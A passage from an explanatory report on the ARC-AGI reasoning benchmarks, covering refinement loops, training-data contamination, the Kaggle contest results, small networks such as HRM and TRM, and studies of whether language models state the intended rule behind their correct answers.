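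Weaker models can gain even more in relative terms. Imbue (2026), another AI company, used a loop that repeatedly alters and selects pieces of code. Imbue reports that the loop multiplied the unaided score of the open model Kimi K2.5 by 2.8 and raised Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to 95%.

These loops work well on ARC because every puzzle includes about three examples with known outputs, so the software can check a proposed rule exactly and with very little computation. ARC Prize thinks that current systems can reliably automate a task if it provides this kind of feedback and the underlying model knows enough about the subject. In an unfamiliar setting, a person or machine often has to act before knowing what counts as success, and a loop like Poetiq's would then have nothing to check its proposals against. ARC Prize also found that the loops it had seen were specific to their domain, so part of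 the credit for their scores belongs to the people who designed them for these puzzles.

### Knowledge-dependent overfitting

ARC Prize's worry about contamination comes from its second condition, knowledge of the subject. Its evidence includes the Gemini 3 Deep Think transcript, in which the model used ARC's colour code although the prompt did not mention it. ARC Prize concluded that the model's training data had included enough ARC data for it to recognise the format from its structure alone.

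In ordinary overfitting, a model memorises its training examples and does badly on new ones, so a low score on a hidden test set reveals the problem. Knowledge-dependent overfitting can raise the hidden score as well, because the model has learned from many public puzzles and can use reasoning to apply that knowledge to similar hidden ones.

The puzzle with the frames shows how practice might change what a puzzle tests. A solver who has never seen such a puzzle must discover that two cells in the corner are an instruction, while one who has worked through hundreds of puzzles with colour keys will look for a key immediately. The experienced solver still has to work out what this key means and can't simply recall the answer, but no longer has to realise that a grid can contain instructions, which is the most original step.

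ARC Prize still says that reasoning models have shown some fluid intelligence. It believes that familiarity helps them solve ARC puzzles, but is not sure how much. It also says that people's ability to reason does not depend on knowledge in the same way. That contrast is probably too sharp, since a chess master reasons much better about chess than about an unfamiliar game.

### The offline contests

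Entrants in the Kaggle contest for ARC-AGI-2 have to work with very little computing power. According to *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (Nguyen and Trinh, 2026), each program runs offline on four modest graphics processors and has 12 hours for 240 hidden tasks, an average of three minutes per task. Half of these tasks are semi-private and half are fully private.

The 2025 competition had 1,455 teams. Two NVIDIA researchers, Ivan Sorokin and Jean-François Puget, won as NVARC, scoring 24.03% on the private tasks at $0.20 per task. They adopted the ARChitects' 2024 approach, including test-time training, and added a large amount of training data. They trained their grid model, which had at most 4 billion parameters, on 3.26 million samples, many of them altered versions of synthetic puzzles.

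As NVIDIA pointed out, this small model had beaten some far larger and more expensive ones, but the best commercial models were already ahead of it by the time ARC Prize announced the results. The ARChitects came second with 16.53%. They had switched to a model that fills in the grid as a two-dimensional picture and repeatedly corrects its output.

The 2026 contest was the last for ARC-AGI-2. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* (2026) set a target of 85% on the private tasks and promised the grand prize to the top score in any case, because there would be no further round. ARC Prize announced the results on 4 December 2026. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that four teams passed 85% and shared a bonus of $150,000. The AI researcher Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25%, which is equivalent to 109.5 of the 120 tasks. (Half-points are possible because some tasks have more than one test input.)

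Chen competed with the Fields Model Initiative, a nonprofit project founded by the Austrian AI researcher Simon Frieder. There were 3,543 teams in the competition, according to the initiative's press release, APA-OTS's *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize* (2026). The release describes the winning system only in outline, as one that used open-source AI and worked out the rules of new puzzles from a few examples. Chen and Frieder have published the code and a paper on the method.

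Nguyen and Trinh's entry was less successful, with a best score of 56.67% on the semi-private tasks, but it shows in detail how a team could improve on the 2025 winner. They tried three open models on the contest hardware.

A version of the NVARC model released by its makers averaged 28.96% on the semi-private tasks. Further training on 1,920 real ARC tasks raised the average to 31.72%, and a more efficient schedule raised it to 33.06%. Nguyen and Trinh also generated 95,993 artificial puzzles from 12,000 different rules, checking that the examples in each puzzle ruled out the most similar competing rules. Training on these puzzles did not improve on the results from the real tasks.

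They did better with Qwen3.8-27B, a reasoning model with 27 billion parameters that writes tens of thousands of tokens before it answers. It started at 26.81%, largely because 12 hours allow only about 62,000 tokens for each test input. Nguyen and Trinh made three changes to how it used that time:

- They forced the model to stop reasoning and answer when it reached a fixed limit.
- They gave every test input one long attempt before any input got a second.
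- After each answer, they had the model write a Python program for the rule and checked it on the examples. The program could then supply the second answer.

The score rose to 44.03%, slightly above the 42.36% that ARC Prize had measured for the original model without a time limit. Nguyen and Trinh had also trained the model on 1,036 of its own correct solutions, but they attribute most of the gain to the new procedure.

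Nguyen and Trinh's third model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, has 125 billion parameters divided among many small sub-networks called experts, but uses only 6 billion parameters for any one token. The full model left little memory free, so it could work on only a few puzzles at once. Nguyen and Trinh removed over two-fifths of the experts, mainly those that seemed to matter least, and stored the rest of the working data more compactly. This increased the room for work in progress from 0.55 million tokens to 1.96 million. The model reached their best score with a tool for checking programs.

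On the same hardware, the team scored about 24 points higher with the newest model than with its improved version of the 2025 winner. This supports ARC Prize's view at the end of 2025 that the remaining accuracy gap was mainly an engineering problem. It does not explain the further gap of about 35 points between this entry and Chen's, and those two scores come from different sets of hidden tasks.

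### Better learning or familiar puzzles

Leaked answers probably don't explain the rise. Chen's program ran offline on tasks that ARC Prize had never shown to a commercial model, so the program had to find the rules itself. It is still unclear how much practice on similar puzzles helped Chen's program and the commercial models do this.

The released version of o3 had probably seen public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles but still failed almost every task in ARC-AGI-2, so familiarity with the grid format alone was clearly not enough. However, o3 came out only a few weeks after ARC Prize published the new type of puzzle, while developers of later models could train on 120 public evaluation tasks and generate as many variations as they liked. Some of the improvement since then may therefore come from practice with colour keys and rules that depend on context.

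The best way to separate the two causes is to compare results from a single model, since the model's knowledge of ARC stays the same. ARC Prize measured Qwen3.8-27B at 22.8% with little reasoning and 42.4% with a lot, and Gemini 3 Pro gained 23 points from Poetiq's loop. These gains came from working longer on each puzzle and checking the results. They are real improvements by Chollet's definition, because the systems used no more examples than before. But they were expensive, and people need far less trial and error.

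Nguyen and Trinh's training experiments come closest to testing the effect of practice directly. Training on nearly 96,000 artificial puzzles did not help, while fewer than 2,000 real ones added almost three points. Resemblance to the test apparently matters more than the amount of practice. The artificial puzzles did look different, with output and input grids sharing the same dimensions in only 10% of their pairs, compared with 70% in the public evaluation tasks. But the model had already practised on millions of samples, so the experiment is weak evidence about the benefit of the first few thousand puzzles. The gain from the real puzzles is also not much larger than the variation between identical runs, which had a standard deviation of about two points.

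The single-model comparisons each show a gain of roughly 20 points, out of a total rise of more than 90. Most of the rest came with new models, each of which probably combined better reasoning with more exposure to ARC. Only a developer could separate these two effects, by training the same model with and without ARC material. Better reasoning probably explains more of the gain, since the hidden puzzles still require a solver to work out new combinations. But developers had known this kind of puzzle for years, so the gain falls short of the developer-aware generalisation that Chollet had asked for. To address this, ARC Prize replaced the static grid puzzles in its third version with games whose rules and goals the player has to discover.

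## Small networks trained only on ARC puzzles

Since 2025, researchers have built small neural networks trained only on ARC puzzles. Some score higher on ARC-AGI-1 than language models thousands of times their size, but they do far worse on ARC-AGI-2. These networks cannot write a sentence or play a game, so their results show that a high score on ARC-AGI-1 does not require general ability. Researchers can also use them to study learning from little data without having to account for what a model learned from the internet.

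### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

Guan Wang and colleagues at Sapient, a company in Singapore, drew wide attention to this approach in June 2025 with their paper *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, which describes ARC-AGI as a test of "general fluid intelligence". Their model, HRM, has 27 million parameters, and they reported that it scored 41% on the public evaluation tasks of ARC-AGI-1.

The name refers to the model's two modules, a slow one for planning and a fast one for details. The design is loosely inspired by the brain. The modules pass results back and forth for a few steps, and then the model produces a complete output grid and a score used to decide whether to stop. If it continues, the next pass starts where the last one ended, up to a limit of 16 passes. ARC Prize calls this repetition the outer loop.

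A language model reads all of a puzzle's examples in its prompt, but HRM receives only one input grid and a label that identifies the puzzle. During training, HRM learns a separate list of numbers for each label. For the invented puzzle in which the solver cuts out the largest shape and mirrors it, HRM would train on each example pair separately, always with the same label, until the label came to represent that rule. In the test, it would receive the new input with that label and have to produce the output.

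HRM therefore cannot attempt a puzzle whose label was missing from its training. A new set of puzzles requires retraining the model with the examples from those puzzles included. The training never includes the answers to the test inputs, so this amounts to test-time training on all the puzzles at once.

ARC Prize trained HRM in this way for its hidden tasks and published the results in August 2025 in *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*. HRM scored 32% on the semi-private ARC-AGI-1 tasks, at $1.48 per task including training, and 2% on the semi-private ARC-AGI-2 tasks. ARC Prize considered the nine-point drop from the public ARC-AGI-1 tasks fairly large, but noted that an overfitted model might have scored 10% or less.

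### Which parts of HRM mattered

Konstantin Schürholt, a researcher at Chollet and Knoop's company Ndea, led experiments for ARC Prize that changed one part of the system at a time.

The hierarchy that gives the model its name contributed little. When the researchers replaced the two modules with an ordinary transformer (the standard network design behind language models) of the same size, it scored within about 5 points of HRM. The transformer had not been tuned and used less computation than HRM, which may explain part of the gap.

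The outer loop mattered much more. Letting the model revise its answer once raised the score by 13 points, and going from one pass to eight doubled the score. Most of the benefit came from using the loop in training. When ARC Prize allowed only one pass in the test, a model trained with up to 16 passes beat one trained with a single pass by more than 15 points.

Flipped, rotated or recoloured copies of the puzzles also helped. Wang and colleagues had used 1,000 copies of each puzzle, but 300 worked nearly as well, and 30 came within 4% of the best result.

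HRM was originally trained on examples from 960 puzzles: the 400 evaluation puzzles, 400 other ARC puzzles and 160 from ConceptARC, an easier set. When ARC Prize trained it on examples from the evaluation puzzles alone, its score fell from 41% to 31%. ARC Prize concluded that HRM mostly learns to solve the particular puzzles it will be tested on, and that little of what it learns from one puzzle carries over to another.

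The second part of this conclusion is doubtful, because a network trained on the 400 evaluation puzzles can still use what it learns from one to solve another. ARC Prize acknowledged this and guessed that HRM would score about 21% if it trained on each puzzle separately. The developer mvakde later tried this with a different small network in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, and the score fell from 44% to 20%. More than half of that network's score therefore depended on training on many puzzles together.

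### The Tiny Recursive Model

*Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) kept the outer loop and removed the hierarchy. Its Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) is a single two-layer network with 7 million parameters. It works with the input grid and its label (x), the current answer (y) and intermediate numbers that serve as a scratchpad (z).

1. The network updates the scratchpad from all three: z ← f(x, y, z). It does this six times.
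2. It then updates the answer from the old answer and the scratchpad: y ← f(y, z). The same network does both jobs, and the absence of x indicates that it should now revise the answer.
3. It goes through steps 1 and 2 three times in all, which makes 21 uses of the network.
4. In training, the program compares the answer with the correct grid and adjusts the weights. To save memory, it traces errors back only through the last of the three repetitions.
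5. The answer and the scratchpad carry over to the next round, for up to 16 rounds.

The network has only two layers but reuses them, so the data passes through 42 layers in each round and 672 in 16 rounds. The network keeps y, its current answer, to improve on, and z, the intermediate work behind that answer.

TRM scored 44.6% on the public evaluation tasks of ARC-AGI-1 and 7.8% on those of ARC-AGI-2. Jolicoeur-Martineau lists scores of 37.0% and 4.9% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 15.8% and 1.3% for DeepSeek R1, which has 671 billion parameters. A larger version of TRM would not necessarily have done better. On very hard Sudoku puzzles, doubling the number of layers while halving the number of scratchpad updates lowered accuracy from 87.4% to 79.5%. She attributes the drop to overfitting, since a bigger network can more easily memorise a small set of examples.

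The paper won first prize in ARC Prize's 2025 paper competition. TRM needed about three days of training on four H100 data-centre processors. *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models* (2025) notes that this was well beyond the limits of the offline contest. The winning NVARC team still included components based on TRM in its system.

TRM also uses HRM's labels. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) reports that replacing the correct label with a blank or random one reduced a trained copy's accuracy to zero. It also attributes 10.75 percentage points of the model's first-attempt accuracy to solving 1,000 altered versions of each puzzle and taking the most common answer.

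The labels also make TRM larger than it appears. mvakde rightly objects that the 7 million figure excludes more than 100 million label weights, and that so many labels make the system more like a lookup table. TRM learns 512 numbers for every altered version of every puzzle. For 960 puzzles with 1,000 versions each, that is about 490 million numbers. The small network does the computing, but much of what TRM has learned about each puzzle may be stored in the labels.

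Later versions have improved mainly on ARC-AGI-1, the easier test. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026) reports 50.0% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8.3% on ARC-AGI-2. It cites 53.8% and 16.0% for URM, a related model that has twice as many network blocks and trains for twice as long.

### Ordinary transformers catch up

In 2026, mvakde showed that such scores do not require recursion (applying the same network over and over to its own output). mvakde trained an eight-layer transformer from scratch in an hour and a half on one RTX 5090, a graphics card for home computers that costs 67 cents to rent for that long. The model scored 44% on the public tasks of ARC-AGI-1 and 7% on ARC-AGI-2, almost the same as TRM. mvakde's earlier version, in *New Pareto Frontier on ARC-AGI*, had scored 27.5% for $2.

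Two design choices accounted for much of the new score. The first gives the model each cell's position and the grid it belongs to. Without this information, the model processes the cells as one long line, and its score fell to 24%. The second gives the model a separate set of learned numbers for each puzzle. Removing these also lowered the score to 24%.

The IT company Cognizant went further, partly by accident. Its researchers wanted a program to guide an evolutionary search and needed a second model to propose answers. The search disappointed them, but the second model was good at the puzzles. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes this model as a transformer with 75 million parameters and a vocabulary of 14 symbols, ten of them for colours.

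Unlike HRM, this model receives a worked example as input when it answers. It also learns to predict four cells ahead at a time, which raised its score from 70% to 76%. It solves several altered versions of each puzzle, and simple checks discard answers that break a pattern common to all the examples, such as a fixed ratio between input and output size. Training and testing together took just over four hours on one H100.

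A faster version reached 44% in 17 minutes, roughly matching TRM's score while using about a thousandth of the processor time. On ARC-AGI-2, the full model scored about 17%, and a group of eight such models reached 22%. These are Cognizant's own figures. The ARC-AGI-1 score comes from the public tasks, so the score on hidden tasks could be lower, as it was for HRM.

The highest reported ARC-AGI-2 score for a network of this size is 35.69%, but it is also the least documented. Faisal reports that a model with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, got this score on the contest's public leaderboard, but does not say who built the model or what data it used. Despite its name, the public leaderboard uses semi-private tasks, according to *ARC Prize 2025*. If the figure is right, the model scored about twice as high as Cognizant's, and did so on hidden puzzles. Yi-Chia Chen's winning program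 scored much higher still, with 91.25% on the private tasks.

### Searching for the shortest description

Two other systems use even less outside data. CompressARC, by Isaac Liao and A. Gu, has only 76,000 parameters and trains on one puzzle at a time. It starts with random weights and searches for the shortest description of the puzzle, counting both the information in the network and any corrections needed to reproduce the known grids. A rule is usually shorter than a list of cells, so the shortest description is likely to contain the rule, which then yields the missing output. CompressARC takes about 20 minutes per puzzle on an ordinary graphics card, and it scored 20% on ARC-AGI-1's evaluation tasks and 4% on ARC-AGI-2.

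AlexNot, from *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026), uses no neural network. Case and Danger built it to find out how far one can get by searching through programs. It repeatedly alters candidate programs and keeps those that are short and reproduce the examples well. Hand-written pattern detectors based on Core Knowledge guide which changes it tries.

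AlexNot scored 13.33% (16 out of 120) on the public tasks of ARC-AGI-2. The same score on the private tasks would have earned third place in the 2025 contest. It used 30 seconds of processor time per puzzle, at a cost of $0.000035. Unlike Johan Wind's program from 2020, AlexNot earned its score on puzzles that ARC Prize had chosen to resist brute-force search.

Case and Danger also combined AlexNot with NVARC's winning system and scored 31.53% on the contest leaderboard. They take this as evidence that neural and symbolic methods work better together. The evidence is weak because the score is less than three points above Nguyen and Trinh's average for the released NVARC model, and identical runs can differ by that much.

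### What the designers supply

| System | Parameters | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | Computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRM | 27 million | 32% (semi-private) | 2% (semi-private) | $1.48 per ARC-AGI-1 task |
| TRM | 7 million, plus labels | 44.6% (public) | 7.8% (public) | about 3 days on four H100s |
| mvakde's transformer | not stated | 44% (public) | 7% | 1.5 hours on one RTX 5090, $0.67 |
| Cognizant's transformer | 75 million | 76% (public) | 17% | just over 4 hours on one H100 |
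| Model reported by Faisal | 76 million | not stated | 35.69% (semi-private) | not stated |
| CompressARC | 76,000 | 20% (evaluation) | 4% | 20 minutes per puzzle on one RTX 4070 |
| AlexNot | none | not stated | 13.33% (public) | 30 processor-seconds per puzzle |

HRM, TRM and the transformers built by mvakde and Cognizant all train on the worked examples of the puzzles in the test and on altered copies of them. The copies teach the networks that a puzzle still makes sense when every grid is rotated or two colors are swapped. Their designers also found ways to preserve the two-dimensional layout of the grids or to link each grid to its puzzle.

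All of this is human knowledge about ARC, so in Chollet's terms it counts as priors, even though no one wrote a rule for any particular puzzle. mvakde admits hating the altered copies for this reason and invites others to find a way to avoid them.

Some researchers said that mvakde's method was training on the test. mvakde replied that the answers stay hidden, and that a test of learning has to let the system learn from the examples. mvakde is right, and ARC Prize has long allowed test-time training. mvakde concedes more to the complaint that learning all the test puzzles at once is unrealistic. A person or robot in an unfamiliar place cannot first study 400 other unfamiliar places together.

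### What a high score can certify

A score of 76% on the public tasks of ARC-AGI-1 could come from a reasoning model that can also write software and prove theorems, or from Cognizant's network, which needs retraining before it can take on a new kind of problem. The score alone does not establish that a system has a general ability to adapt. It also does not show that large models lack this ability, since two systems can reach the same score in different ways.

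The results on ARC-AGI-2 support this sceptical reading. Cognizant's model scored less than a quarter as high on ARC-AGI-2 as on ARC-AGI-1, and TRM about a sixth as high. TRM had trained on the new puzzles' own examples, so the drop can't be explained by the puzzles being unfamiliar. More likely, these methods can fit one simple rule to a few examples but do poorly when several rules interact. People's average score falls much less, from 77% to about 60%, though these figures come from different studies.

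The released version of o3, a large model, also lost nearly all of its score on ARC-AGI-2, so a steep drop is not unique to small networks. Large models' scores recovered within a year, but after an unknown amount of training on similar puzzles.

This is why mvakde regards the small networks as the better measure of learning from little data. Their builders can publish the whole training set, often about a thousand puzzles, and anyone can repeat the experiment. If two such networks train on the same puzzles, the one that scores higher has learned more from them. mvakde proposes that ARC Prize keep its first two tests for this purpose, ban artificial puzzles and rank the small systems separately. *A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks* (2026) similarly argues that anyone comparing ARC systems should state how new the tasks were and how much each system had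 been adapted to them.

The argument is convincing as long as the training data are fixed. The 35.69% score is strong evidence of better learning if the model trained on the same thousand puzzles as TRM, but much weaker evidence if it trained on millions of artificial ones. Even the strictest of these systems need far more practice than people do. TRM goes through its training puzzles up to 100,000 times, whereas the median human attempt on ARC-AGI-2 takes 2.3 minutes.

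The small networks are also hard to interpret. HRM and TRM output a grid but no rule, and ARC Prize suspects that HRM will not generalise well because its program stays implicit in the weights. AlexNot's programs are readable, so a person can check whether a correct answer came from the rule the puzzle's author intended.

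## Whether models find the intended rule

A correct output grid does not show which rule produced it, because several rules can lead to the same grid. Language models, unlike AlexNot, have no readable program to inspect, so researchers have asked them to state their rule along with their answer. In the most detailed study, about a quarter of o3's correct answers came with a rule that the puzzle's designers had not intended or that did not fit all the examples. When models saw the puzzles as pictures, they often stated the right rule but got the grid wrong.

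### ConceptARC

Much of this research comes from the group of Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute. It uses *The ConceptARC Benchmark*, a set of puzzles in the ARC format that Mitchell and two colleagues designed to be easy for people. The set has ten puzzles for each of 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "same and different". Each puzzle has three test grids, for a total of 480.

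Grouping puzzles by concept helps check whether a solver has understood it. One puzzle might require the solver to recolour whatever is inside a box, and another to delete it. A solver that completes the first but fails the second may have relied on some feature of the first puzzle other than the concept of being inside.

*Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (Mitchell, 2023) found that people did much better than OpenAI's GPT-4. GPT-4V, the version that could process images, did substantially worse than the text-only version.

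### Asking models for their rule

Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison with the reasoning models o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. Their paper, *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, first appeared as *Do AI Models Perform Human-like Abstract Reasoning Across Modalities?* Each model received the puzzles both as rows of digits and as pictures, with and without access to Python. It had one attempt at each test grid and had to give both a rule in plain English and an output grid. The human data came from the original ConceptARC study, in which online participants saw pictures and drew their answers.

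The researchers then sorted the rules by hand. An intended rule uses the concept the designers had in mind. An unintended rule fits every example but relies on something else. A wrong rule fails on at least one example, though it can still produce the right test grid by luck.

The table gives the results for models that could run Python. The last three columns cover only the correct grids.

| Solver | Format | Correct grids | Intended rule | Unintended rule | Wrong rule |
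|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | text | 75.6% | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | text | 60.4% | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | text | 55.0% | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% |
| o3 | image | 29.2% | 70.0% | 19.3% | 10.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | image | 5.8% | 78.6% | 3.6% | 17.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | image | 6.9% | 57.6% | 6.1% | 33.3% |
| People | image | 73.0% | 74.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% |

When tasks were presented as text, o3 scored slightly higher than people, but 27% of its correct answers came with an unintended or wrong rule, compared with 7% for people. The human figure is uncertain because the researchers could not classify another 19% of people's rules. If all of those had been unintended or wrong, the human figure would have been about the same as o3's.

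People also wrote more often about shapes and objects in their rules, while the models wrote more about cells, rows and values. The format may partly explain this, since the models in this comparison had received digits and the people had seen pictures. Beger and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether people given digits would take the same shortcuts.

A model may not have used the rule it stated, but the stated rule matched the grid the model produced in over 90% of the cases the researchers checked. When each model tried a sample of the puzzles three times, its rule fell into the same category all three times in only about 55% of cases. The percentages therefore describe general tendencies, and a model that misses the intended rule for a puzzle may well find it on another run.

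### A shortcut that works by coincidence

In one ConceptARC puzzle, a participant correctly described the intended rule as "Select the colour that is in the middle of the input." Claude's rule was to find the colours that occur least often, sort them by their number codes and return the second one, or the only one if there is just one. Claude's rule fitted all the examples and gave the right answer on the test grid.

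An invented example shows how this can happen. A row has three cells, coloured blue, red and green, which have the codes 1, 2 and 3. Each colour occurs once, so Claude's rule sorts all three by code and returns the second, red. That answer is correct because red is also in the middle of the row. If the last two cells are swapped, the middle colour is green, but Claude's rule still returns red. A person who had understood the puzzle would find the second row no harder than the first.

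Claude's rule also relies on the order of the file format's colour codes. That order is arbitrary, and someone looking at coloured squares has no reason to think that red comes between blue and green.

Other shortcuts use real features of the picture. In a puzzle about overlapping shapes, Claude identified the bottom shape as the one that filled the smallest share of the rectangle around it. This often works because the shapes on top hide part of the one below. According to Beger and colleagues, the rule would also have given the right answer on the puzzle's other test grids. It would fail if a thin, hollow shape lay on top of a solid one.

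People also settle for rules that are too simple. In *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) had a language model make small changes to the correct program for an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle to try to reproduce a person's wrong answer. This worked for about half of the wrong answers they studied. One participant had apparently chosen the rightmost object when the rule called for the least common one. Choosing the rightmost object fits the first two examples but not the third.

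Of the human errors that one study could reproduce, 21% were reproduced by programs that fitted some of the examples and 1.7% by programs that fitted all of them. Beger and colleagues found that 52% of o3's wrong answers in text came with an unintended rule that fitted every example. The two studies used different puzzles and methods, so their figures are only roughly comparable, but they suggest that people tend to stop checking too early, while o3 kept going until it had a rule that fitted, even if the rule was strange.

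### Seeing the grid and reasoning about it

Without Python, none of the three models solved more than 7% of the ConceptARC test grids from pictures. Python raised o3's score to 29%, probably because o3 could then use image-processing software to read the grid.

All three models stated the intended rule more often than they produced the correct grid (40% versus 29% for o3, and 24% versus 6% for Gemini). The models often got the grid size wrong or put an object slightly out of place. The researchers found visual errors of this kind in 49% of o3's answers, 60% of Claude's and 77% of Gemini's.

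Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning*, tried to separate perception from reasoning by dividing the task into two stages. First, a model described each picture in words without seeing the others, so it could not compare them to look for a rule. Then a model solved the puzzle using the pictures and their descriptions.

On Mini-ARC, a set of puzzles with smaller grids, the descriptions raised GPT-4o's score from 8% to 20%. On two other sets of visual puzzles, the gains were 11 and 12.5 percentage points. In one of these sets, ACRE, the task is to work out which objects make a board light up. LLaVA-1.5, an older open model, scored 22% on ACRE on its own, 34.5% with its own descriptions and 82.5% with descriptions by GPT-4o. GPT-4o alone scored 93%, so most of the difference between the two models on this test came from how well they perceived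 the images.

Wang and colleagues also read the models' explanations and attributed about 80% of the failures to perception. This probably overstates the importance of perception, since they assigned each failure to the first step that went wrong. A model that misread the grid might have failed to find the rule even if it had read the grid correctly. In a sample of 50 Mini-ARC puzzles, the descriptions reduced perception errors from 39 to 24, but reasoning errors rose from 5 to 13. The instructions for the descriptions also told the model to attend to objects, colours and shapes, which may have helped it decide which features mattered as well as perceive the grid.

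Removing the rule altogether is a simpler way to test perception. *Can Vision-Language Models See Squares?* (2026) reports an experiment in which models from three families only had to copy 15-by-15 grids of filled and empty cells. Every grid was shown as an image, with the cells drawn as text characters in one version and as black and white squares in the other. With squares, the models got 60% to 73% of the cells right. Between 58% and 89% of the cells in each grid were empty, so a model could have scored about as well by calling every cell empty. On a stricter measure of how well a model finds the filled cells, models scored 34 to 54 points lower with squares than with characters.

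The weakness may lie less in a model's vision component than in how the rest of the model uses its output. *Grid2Matrix* (2026) reports that the vision components of open models retain much more of a coloured grid than the models' written answers express. Pictures of grids are also not inherently hard for neural networks. In *ARC Is a Vision Problem!*, Hu, Cy and colleagues (2025) trained a standard vision network, VARC, on ARC puzzles alone. It scored 60.4% on ARC-AGI-1 with image-like input and test-time training.

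The ConceptARC study used the same models and puzzles for text and images, so perception explains most of the gap between the two conditions. It does not explain the models' mistakes in text. Even with good descriptions, GPT-4o failed four-fifths of the Mini-ARC puzzles in the study by Wang and colleagues.

### Tests of newer models

No one appears to have repeated the classification of stated rules with models from 2026, so the shares of intended and unintended rules come from older models. Several newer studies cover related questions.

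The closest is by Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*. They tested five models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, on the 400 public training puzzles of ARC-AGI-1. Besides solving the puzzle, a model had to use its rule in five other ways:

- write a program for the rule
- judge whether new pairs of grids follow it
- invent a new pair that does
- repair a faulty pair
- work backwards from an output to a possible input

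The three commercial models solved 84% to 89% of the ordinary puzzles. Each of the five models passed all five extra tests on only 21% to 58% of the puzzles. Part of this drop comes from requiring a model to pass every test. A model that passed each test 85% of the time, independently of the others, would pass all five on only 44% of the puzzles.

To see how much the variety of tests mattered, the researchers took 20 puzzles on which GPT-5.4 had passed everything. Five different tests exposed a failure in 25.5% of trials, while the same kind of test repeated five times exposed one in 20.2%. Most of the failures therefore look like ordinary inconsistency. When a model had written a correct program but got another test wrong, its wrong answer matched its own program only 21% of the time. These models had found a working rule but failed to apply it in a fresh conversation, which is a different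 fault from taking a shortcut.

The team made 50 new puzzles by hand, and no model passed all five tests more than 8% of the time. The team did not measure how people would do and mostly ran the models at low reasoning settings.

Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, looked for shortcuts by adding more test grids. They generated 1,600 new puzzles for the same 16 concepts, each with three examples and ten test grids. The best open model they tested, Qwen3.5-27B, solved at least one test grid on 93% of the puzzles but all ten on only 23%.

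This could mean that the model often found a rule that worked only in some cases, but errors in applying the right rule would also lower the score. A model that always found the right rule but made a mistake on one grid in 20 would complete all ten grids on only 60% of the puzzles. Better evidence comes from VARC, which the researchers trained from scratch on the new puzzles. It solved all ten test grids on 2% of the puzzles when given three examples of each, and on 58% when given 24. VARC apparently learned partial rules from three examples, which further examples could correct, though a pretrained reasoning model may learn differently.

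Newer models may also still rely on colour codes. Beger and colleagues replaced the ten digits with symbols such as "&" and "#" and tested GPT-5.2. Its score on the public evaluation puzzles fell from about 79% to 65% on ARC-AGI-1, and from 23% to 15% on ARC-AGI-2. The researchers suspect that training on ARC puzzles had made the model dependent on the usual digits, which would fit ARC Prize's evidence of contamination. The symbols might also just be harder to read.

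There is less evidence on how well newer models interpret images. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro, when given a picture of the board, needed about a tenth as many moves on the first level of one ARC-AGI-3 game as it did without one. This result comes from a single trial, but it is the opposite of what happened with the older models on ConceptARC.

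### Whether hidden tasks catch shortcuts

Mitchell's group concludes that judging models by accuracy alone can overstate their grasp of abstract concepts in text and understate it in images. One reply is that ARC Prize penalises shortcuts because it scores models on hidden puzzles and requires every cell to be correct, so a rule that fits the examples only by coincidence will often fail on the test grid. Vahdati and colleagues add that the designers of ARC-AGI-2 built in subtle differences between the correct rule and plausible wrong ones.

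The group's own results partly support this reply. Across the three models' text results in the 2025 study, about half of the unintended rules led to a wrong grid, compared with roughly one in nine of the intended rules. If such shortcuts still failed half of the time, a model that scored 95% on ARC-AGI-2 could have used them on at most about a tenth of the puzzles. This limit is rough because the failure rate comes from older models that had one attempt at easier puzzles, and stronger models may find shortcuts that fail less often.

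However, the other half of the unintended rules still gave correct answers, and keeping the puzzles secret would not have changed that. Claude found its rule for the middle colour in the puzzle's own examples, so it could do the same with a puzzle nobody had seen before. A test grid exposes such a rule when the coincidence behind the rule no longer holds. Most ARC puzzles have only one test grid, and Claude's rule for overlapping shapes would have given correct answers on all three test grids in ConceptARC. More test grids would help, as would recolouring the puzzles, because a rule based on colour codes would then give inconsistent answers. Some contest entries already compare answers across recoloured copies.

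Keeping puzzles secret does not correct the underestimate that occurs when models are shown puzzles as images, since a model that misreads public grids will misread secret ones too. This matters little for the ARC-AGI-1 and 2 scores in the earlier sections, because ARC Prize gives models those puzzles as text, but it matters more for claims about how a model would cope in a setting where it has to rely on visual input. *Implicit Rule Induction with Test-Time Task Embeddings in ARC-like Tasks* (2026) recommends that researchers measure finding a rule separately from carrying it out wherever they can.

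## How ARC-AGI-3 works and how it is scored

ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. Players of its games have to find out by experiment what each move does and how to win, because the games have no worked examples like those in the grid puzzles. Players score higher if they need fewer moves relative to first-time human players.

### What the player gets

Each of the 135 games takes place on a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. The player makes a move, sees the resulting grid and makes another. If an object slides across the screen between moves, the player sees a short series of frames. Nothing happens while the player thinks, because the designers wanted to test reasoning rather than reflexes.

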